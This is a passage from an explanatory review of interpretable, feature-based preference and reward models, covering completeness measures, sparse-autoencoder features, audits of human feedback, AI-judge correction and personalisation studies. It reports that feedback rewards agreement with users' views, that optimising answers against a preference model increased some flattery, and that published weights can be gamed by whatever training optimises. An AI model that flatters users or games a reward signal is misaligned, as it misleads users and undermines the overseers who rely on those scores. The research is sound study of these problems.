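(62.63 − 50) / (63.75 − 50) = 92%

The 92% is only an upper bound on completeness, because it uses the best known model's performance as the ceiling. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that another algorithm's performance is a lower bound on what is achievable. The next table repeats the calculation with other ceilings, the last two of which are hypothetical.

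| Assumed ceiling | Accuracy | Completeness of the 29 features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-designed features | 63.75% | 92% |
| Embeddings, fitted on all training pairs | 64.88% | 85% |
| Hypothetical | 70% | 63% |
| Hypothetical | 75% | 51% |

By the first standard, a feature set containing only the number of words in a reply would be 67% complete. Sampling error also makes the features' completeness uncertain. Even if the ceiling of 63.75% were exact, the 95% interval around their accuracy would correspond to completeness between 68% and 116%.

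A lookup table would give a better upper limit on accuracy, but it needs many responses to each pair, and most preference datasets have only one. A developer could have 20 people label each of a few hundred pairs. If an average of 70% agreed with the majority, no model that makes the same prediction for everyone could be right much more than 70% of the time. Collecting several labels per pair is impossible on ChangeMyView, because only the person who wrote the post can say whether a reply changed their mind.

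Even an exact completeness figure would describe only predictions on one dataset. *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with a second measure, restrictiveness, which is based on how well a model can also fit made-up data. Together, the two measures separate models that fit because they describe behaviour well from models that would fit almost anything. Completeness also scores only a model's best-fitting version, as *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes. Weights fitted on recipes could therefore do much worse on legal questions than the measure suggests.

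### Filling the gap

The remedy that changes the model least is to ask the language model for more features, aimed at the pairs the current model gets wrong. Each useful feature adds one row with a name and a weight, so the model gets longer but stays readable. The existing weights also change. In the example model, adding accuracy lowers the weight on length from 0.57 to about zero, and anyone who drew conclusions from the old weight has to withdraw them. The longer answer is less accurate in 20% of pairs, which is enough to separate the two features. With 400 pairs in total, the new weight on length would usually be within 0.28 of zero.

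A language model that left out a property once may leave it out again unless it is asked in a different form, for example through many comparisons instead of one long prompt. Each new round of proposals also adds candidate features that can pass testing by chance, and the preference pairs it uses can no longer serve as test data.

People can add features too. A recruiter would probably have thought of the university's reputation at once. Such features reduce readability the least, because the people who use the model already know what they mean. However, people mostly add features they expect to matter, so this does little to catch important features that nobody expected.

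Adding a missing feature also doesn't help much if the scorer can't measure it reliably. For example, a scorer often can't tell from an answer alone whether it is correct. Suppose we add "more accurate" to the model, but the scorer picks the wrong answer as more accurate in a random 15% of pairs. The fitted weight on accuracy is then 0.53 instead of 1, and the weight on length is still 0.37. Most of the bias remains, but readers may trust the weight on length more than before because the list of features now looks complete.

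A third option is to leave the gap unnamed and let a neural network fill it. The log-odds of choosing A over B then become

w·(f(A) − f(B)) + g(A) − g(B)

where g is an opaque score for whatever the named features leave out. This remainder term can raise accuracy to that of an opaque model, and its size is a rough measure of how much is missing. For a single prediction, however, it can override everything a reader understands. In the original example with steps, sources and length, the named features add up to 0.5 in favour of A. A remainder of −0.9 reduces the chance of A from 62% to 40%, and nobody can say why.

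Adding a remainder doesn't necessarily correct the weights on the named features. If those weights are fitted first and then frozen, the weight on length stays at 0.57, and the remainder network has to learn both the effect of accuracy and a correction for length. If both parts are fitted together, the weight on length can fall to zero, but the network can also represent length itself, so the split between them is arbitrary. Penalizing the network fixes the split by moving as much as possible into the named features, but this brings back some of the bias. A developer who uses a remainder should at least report how often it reverses the named features' prediction.

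How a model combines its features matters as much as whether they have names. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 256 directions in a language model's internal activity, 128 that were active more often in preferred answers and 128 in rejected ones. A small neural network with 512 hidden units turns an answer's 256 values into a preference score. With about 1,000 training examples, this model was the most accurate of those tested on a truthfulness dataset and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. But the network has more than 130,000 weights, and each direction's effect depends on the values of the others, so a reader couldn't look up how much a direction counts even if it had a perfect name.

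The last remedy also searches a network's representations, but it still ends with a simple regression. Movva and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features in the answers' embeddings before a language model named any of them. The list can therefore include a difference that no language model would have proposed.

The method was tested on seven datasets, and its predictions were measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives the first answer a higher probability of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing scores 0.5. The 32 features averaged 0.672, and an opaque reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. By the paper's calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement from the full embeddings. These percentages are a kind of completeness measure, with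 an opaque model as the ceiling. About a third of the reward model's improvement had no counterpart among the features, and adding more features mostly produced near-duplicates.

Movva and colleagues also compared their autoencoder's features with those of Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles. They took the top ten features from each method on five datasets and counted how many significantly predicted the choices after controlling for length. The autoencoder had 43 such features out of 50, and the prompting method had 28. On LMArena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, the prompting method missed two of the largest effects. Answers that refused a request had a win rate 31 points lower, and answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 points higher. The refusals were often correct responses to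 harmful requests. A language model asked to explain a choice may seldom suggest that the user wanted the harmful answer.

The winning method's developers ran this comparison, and the results don't entirely favor their method. When they put both lists into one regression, 34 of the autoencoder's features and 21 of the prompting method's remained significant, so each list contained information that the other lacked. On the safety dataset, 8 of the prompting method's ten features remained significant, compared with only 4 of the autoencoder's.

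Features named after the autoencoder finds them are harder to interpret than proposed ones, because the name is a guess about a set of numbers and may fit them only loosely. The autoencoder also can't find what the embeddings don't represent. They may not represent whether a statement is true, and this study could hardly have revealed that, because the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers. Using both kinds of list would supply some of the features each one misses, but the reader would then have twice as many to interpret, many of them overlapping.

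## What can people do with a preference model they can read?

Reading a long list of weighted features is worth the effort only if it lets people do something they couldn't do with a single preference score. Researchers have used models with named features to check what human feedback rewards, correct AI judges, learn one person's tastes, and let that person correct the model.

### Checking what feedback rewards

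A 2023 study of flattery by Sharma and colleagues was an early audit of this kind, based on the helpfulness judgments in HH-RLHF. Some of its 24 features are general, such as "truthful", "funny" and "authoritative". Two others cover agreement with the user's views, one for views the user states and one for views the user only implies.

They fitted the weights with Bayesian logistic regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one best value. Their prior was a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.01, which is sharply peaked at zero. With this prior, the most probable weights are the same as those from an L1 penalty with λ = 1/0.01 = 100.

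The fitted model predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out choices correctly. A conventional preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. With 1,000 pairs the margin of error is almost 3 points, so the two models are about equally accurate. Accuracy matters for an audit because an auditor could learn little about people from the weights of a model that predicted their choices badly.

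With everything else equal, a single feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56% at most (a weight of 0.24). Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest features. Truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour, so the annotators weren't simply rewarding flattery.

Agreement's high rank is based on the combined effect of two agreement features, which the researchers reported because the fit couldn't separate them well. Combining overlapping features is sensible, but the ranking then compares the sum of two weights with the single weights of other features. "Friendly" and "empathetic" might also have ranked higher if the researchers had added their weights together.

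Sharma and colleagues also refitted the model on six subsets of the data and with one feature left out at a time. In some of these fits, authoritativeness ranked above agreement. Leaving out a known feature gives some idea of how a missing one could change the results, but it can't show the effect of an unlisted influence stronger than any of the 24 features.

The narrow prior makes the audit less informative about rare features. Suppose 5,000 pairs differ on some feature, and the answer with more of it wins 56% of the time. A penalty of 100 moves 100 wins to the losing side, which lowers the win rate to 54%. Suppose only 600 pairs differ in humour, and the funnier answer wins 60% of the time. That is 60 more wins than an even split would give, which is less than the penalty of 100, so the most probable weight on humour is zero. A reader would conclude that the annotators didn't care about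 humour, although they favoured it more strongly than the first feature.

A developer who finds an unwanted weight on agreement can set it to zero and leave the other weights alone. Removing the feature and refitting would work less well, because overlapping features would take over part of its effect. Suppose agreement has a weight of 0.24 and friendliness 0.20, and the more agreeable answer is also the friendlier one in 80% of pairs. After refitting, friendliness would get a weight of about 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.34, and agreeable answers would keep part of their advantage.

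After their readable model pointed to a problem with flattery, Sharma and colleagues tested the opaque preference model behind Claude 2 instead of editing weights. They optimised answers to score well on it, which increased some forms of flattery and decreased others, perhaps because agreement is only one of several things the model rewards. They also put an explicit request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the opaque model scored it. Selecting answers with this modified version gave more truthful results than selecting with the original.

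An audit is more informative when researchers fit the same features to several judges. Calderon and colleagues found that "accuracy" and "factuality" got no weight in their model of human choices but were among the top features for GPT-4o. "Expertise" and "depth of knowledge" had high weights for both people and language models. The researchers suggest that language models are better than non-expert voters at checking an answer's claims.

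The accuracy scores helped to predict GPT-4o's choices, so pure noise in the scores can't explain why accuracy got zero weight in the models fitted to people's choices. But the scores may reflect how accurate an answer looks to a language model, and the L1 penalty may have shifted some of accuracy's effect on people to the weight for "expertise". The finding also applies mostly to Reddit voters. The HH-RLHF annotators rewarded truthfulness, so a company that wants to know what its own annotators reward needs to audit its own data.

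### Correcting an AI judge

A gap between human weights and an AI judge's weights suggests what the judge overlooks. Calderon and colleagues tried to use such gaps when a judge's choice changed after they swapped the order of the answers. They treated these cases as ties.

They fitted one model to the human choices and one to the judge's choices, leaving out ties. They then gave a language model four features and asked which answer matched them better. They tested four sets of features: those with the largest human weights, those with the largest judge weights, those whose human weight exceeded the judge's by the most, and, as a control, four random features.

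The table shows the gain in agreement with the human labels on the ties, in percentage points. Each figure is the average over five sets of ties, three from Gemini-1.5-Flash and two from GPT-4o-mini under different prompts. An unresolved tie counts as half right, so a gain of 5 points means 55% agreement.

| Question put to the tie-breaker | Gemini-1.5-Flash breaks the tie | GPT-4o-mini breaks the tie |
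|---|---|---|
| which answer is better? | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| which fits four random features? | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| which fits the judge's own top four? | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| which fits people's top four? | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| which fits the four with the largest gap? | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Random features gained about 3 points, so only gains beyond that are evidence for the weights. People's top features did better than random ones in all ten combinations of tie-breaking model and tie set, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, and the features with the largest gap did better than random ones by 1.6 to 5.6 points. The ten results aren't independent, because the tie sets overlap and the same two models broke all the ties.

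Describing the features in words to a language model and letting it pick the winner is a harder test than using the regression to pick, because it works only if the words convey some of what the weights measured.

The practical gain is small, however. When Gemini-1.5-Flash used the features with the largest gap to break its own ties, agreement on those ties rose by 5.2 points. Ties made up 21.3% of pairs, so overall agreement rose by about 1.1 points.

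Agreeing more with people doesn't always make a judge better, either. For GPT-4o, the same subtraction would push "accuracy" and "factuality" to the bottom of the list, because GPT-4o gave them a lot of weight and people gave them none. The corrected judge would agree more with Reddit voters but give less weight to facts. Because the weights are readable, a developer can at least notice this and leave those features out of the correction.

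### Learning one person's preferences

Averages over thousands of voters are a poor guide to what a particular person wants to read. Handa and colleagues tested their question-asking system, OPEN, on individual news readers. They recruited English speakers in the United States and divided them into six groups of 39 to 48 people. Each person answered questions about their interests for five minutes, then made 15 choices, each between two New York Times articles, seeing only the headlines and opening lines. The articles ranged from weekly cooking ideas to the fighting in Myanmar.

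The researchers measured how far accuracy on the 15 pairs rose above its starting level and added up this gain over the whole conversation. A method therefore gets no credit for good guesses made before the first answer. If two methods both end 10 points above where they began, the one that gets there in fewer questions scores higher.

OPEN did best when it both selected the questions and made the predictions. The score fell when GPT-4 chose the comparison questions freely. When GPT-4 made the predictions, asking open-ended questions worked better than asking for comparisons, but still not as well as the full system. Some participants found the open-ended conversations repetitive, and one wrote that the chatbot behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

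Participants ranked the features by importance, and the researchers converted the rankings into weights that fell either in equal steps or exponentially. Both versions were poor substitutes for the learned weights. Part of the problem may be that "importance" is ambiguous. A reader who can't stand celebrity news might rank it first, because it settles many choices, or last, because they never want to read it. The ranking doesn't record which of these the reader meant, while the sign of a fitted weight shows whether a feature counts for or against an article.

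In one arm, naming the features in plain words wasn't enough to make OPEN's questions readable. Participants received the questions as rows of zeros and ones, along with descriptions of the features, and had to work out what each option meant. Predictions became significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

Everyone saw the same 15 pairs of articles on a single topic, so the results may depend on which articles the researchers paired. The six arms differed in how the system asked questions and made predictions, so they don't show whether people could have found or fixed mistakes in their own weights.

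### Editing the model in words

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested that directly in 2026. Their method describes what a preference model infers from each choice in a short sentence, which the person can then correct. It names the features before it fits anyone's weights:

1. A language model gives five reasons for each option in 100 pairs of options.
2. It groups the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into features, each with a description of its low and high ends.
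3. It compares options on each feature, and a program turns the results into scores.
4. For each feature, the program finds the direction in the embeddings that best predicts the scores.

A person makes choices only after that. The features for films include emotional depth, action intensity and family-friendly content. After each choice, the program picks the three features on which the two options differed most and turns each into a statement. If the chosen film has far more action than the other, the statement might be "You love action intensity". The statements about films use a scale that runs from "prefer to skip" through "aren't into", "are indifferent to" and "like" to "love".

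When editing the statements, some participants could only affirm or remove each one, so they couldn't express the opposite view. Others could change a statement's level. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the five levels count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and suppose action intensity comes up after four choices, with the levels "love", "love", "like" and "aren't into". The average is (2 + 2 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1. Removing both "love" statements sets them to 0 and lowers the average to 0, while changing both to "aren't into" lowers it to −0.5.

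The final fit pulls the person's weights towards these averages, rescaled to match the size of the weights fitted from choices alone.

In the experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each person made 20 choices. A third of the participants saw no statements, and for them the ten named directions were more accurate than ten random ones by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

The next table gives the gain from editing over the same ten features without edits. The tuned settings, which include how strongly edits count, come from other participants' data. The live settings are the ones the program used during the experiment. The last column shows how participants compared a summary of their preferences that used their edits with one that didn't, on a six-point scale where positive values favour the one with edits.

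| Experiment | Kind of editing | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preference for edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | affirm or remove | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Dilemmas | choose a level | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Films | affirm or remove | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.07 |
| Films | choose a level | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.37 |

At the tuned settings, editing helped significantly in three of the four groups. At the live settings, it helped significantly only when people affirmed or removed statements about dilemmas. The live settings gave the edits too much influence, and the best amount differed between the two topics. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method on a new topic.

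Edits helped most after the first few choices, when the model had little other information. By the end of the 20 choices, the gap between the models with and without edits had narrowed. Editing therefore seems most useful for a new user.

All four groups preferred the edited summary, even the people who affirmed or removed statements about films, whose edits did not improve accuracy. They may have recognised their own corrections. A developer can't treat users' approval of a description as evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

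A comparison with simulated participants also suggests that people's corrections contain errors. The researchers simulated people who cared about two or three of the ten features and made mistakes in about one edit in ten. With the settings used in the live study, the simulated edits raised accuracy more than the real ones in all four groups. The difference was largest for people who chose levels for dilemmas, where edits raised accuracy by 5.7 points in simulation and 1.1 in the live study. Real people also care about things outside the ten features, so the difference doesn't only reflect how well they know themselves.

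Users can't add features through the interface. Each film's description included its director and leading actors, but none of the ten features covers either, so someone who picks films by director couldn't express that preference. Researchers also haven't tested the method with participants on answers from language models. The 15 features they found for those answers captured only 6% of the variation between answers in the embeddings, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

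### Do people do better when they can see the weights?

All these uses assume that people understand a linear model better when they can see its weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 participants. Calderon and colleagues cite the paper to support using a linear model with few features, but its results only partly support this.

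Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and the researchers either showed or hid its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged 12 apartments. They first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

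People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who hadn't seen the weights. On the unusual apartments, they were less likely than that group to correct the model's mistake.

The second experiment used lower prices and had much the same results. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of visible weights practically disappeared. The researchers suspect that the numbers had overloaded people, who then overlooked the strange floor plan. An unplanned later analysis of the first two experiments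 fits this explanation. The group that saw eight weights was the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

The same thing could happen with a preference model. Suppose an answer about the wine stain gives four numbered steps, one of which is to soak the wool in boiling water. In the table of weights, the answer gets 0.8 for concrete steps. A reviewer checking the arithmetic may miss that the advice would ruin the sweater. The third and fourth experiments suggest two precautions. Reviewers can choose an answer before they see the weights, and a program can flag pairs with unusual combinations of features.

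Predicting a model's output is also easier than working out how to change it, so *Rules or Weights?* (2026) has participants do both. In one task they predict the output, with logistic regression weights as one of the explanations provided. In the other they change a single attribute so that the output changes. In the running example with steps, sources and length, answer A scores 0.5 higher than answer B. Citing a source would only bring B level with A, but giving concrete steps would put B ahead by 0.3, so a reader who understands the model should pick the steps.

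Predicting the size of a change is harder, because a weight acts on log-odds rather than on probability. A common shortcut is to divide the weight by four, so that 0.8 becomes 20 percentage points. This is nearly right starting from 50%, but starting from 90% it would give 110%. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) describes a test in which participants see the coefficients of a small logistic model and of a linear version of it, without being told which is which, and predict how far each output will move. Researchers could give the same test to people who audit preference models, using real features and pairs.

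### Opaque scores, long lists and published weights

Anyone can look up the floor area used in the apartment experiments, but a score for warmth comes from a neural network and may not measure warmth. If a "friendly tone" score actually counts exclamation marks, a developer who sets its weight to zero makes the model ignore exclamation marks but doesn't change how it scores friendliness.

A feature's name can mislead people even when its scores are accurate. One feature for moral dilemmas is labelled "informality", but its description is about avoiding legal or official procedures in favour of direct solutions, not casual manners. The language model first called it "formality avoidance", and an automatic step replaced that with a more readable label. Participants had five practice choices with feedback, each on a single feature, to learn what ten such labels meant. Anyone who misunderstood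 a label would have changed a different preference from the one they intended.

The length of the list is another obstacle. If eight weights are already too many for some readers, few will be able to follow the dozens of non-zero weights in Calderon and colleagues' model of human choices. An explanation of a single choice can be shorter, because it needs only the features with the largest contributions, but the omitted features can together outweigh the displayed ones. Suppose three displayed features together favour A by 0.9, which alone would give A a 71% chance, and forty small omitted features together favour B by 1.1. The model then gives A only a 45% chance, and the display seems to contradict the prediction. Adding a line for "all other features: −1.1" would fix this.

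Publishing the weights tells people what to optimise. In Calderon and colleagues' intervention test on judges, language models wrote answers to suit a judge's top features. Job applicants could do the same with an employer's model. If "describes AI experience" had a weight of 0.8, the first applicants to add a paragraph about it would raise their chance against an equal rival from 50% to 69%, even if they had little experience. Once everyone had added it, the feature would cancel out of every comparison, and the model would no longer pick out the applicants who have the experience.

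Keeping the weights secret would slow this down, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the model. Secrecy gives no protection when a developer uses the model to train an assistant, because training favors whatever scores well, even if nobody has read the weights.
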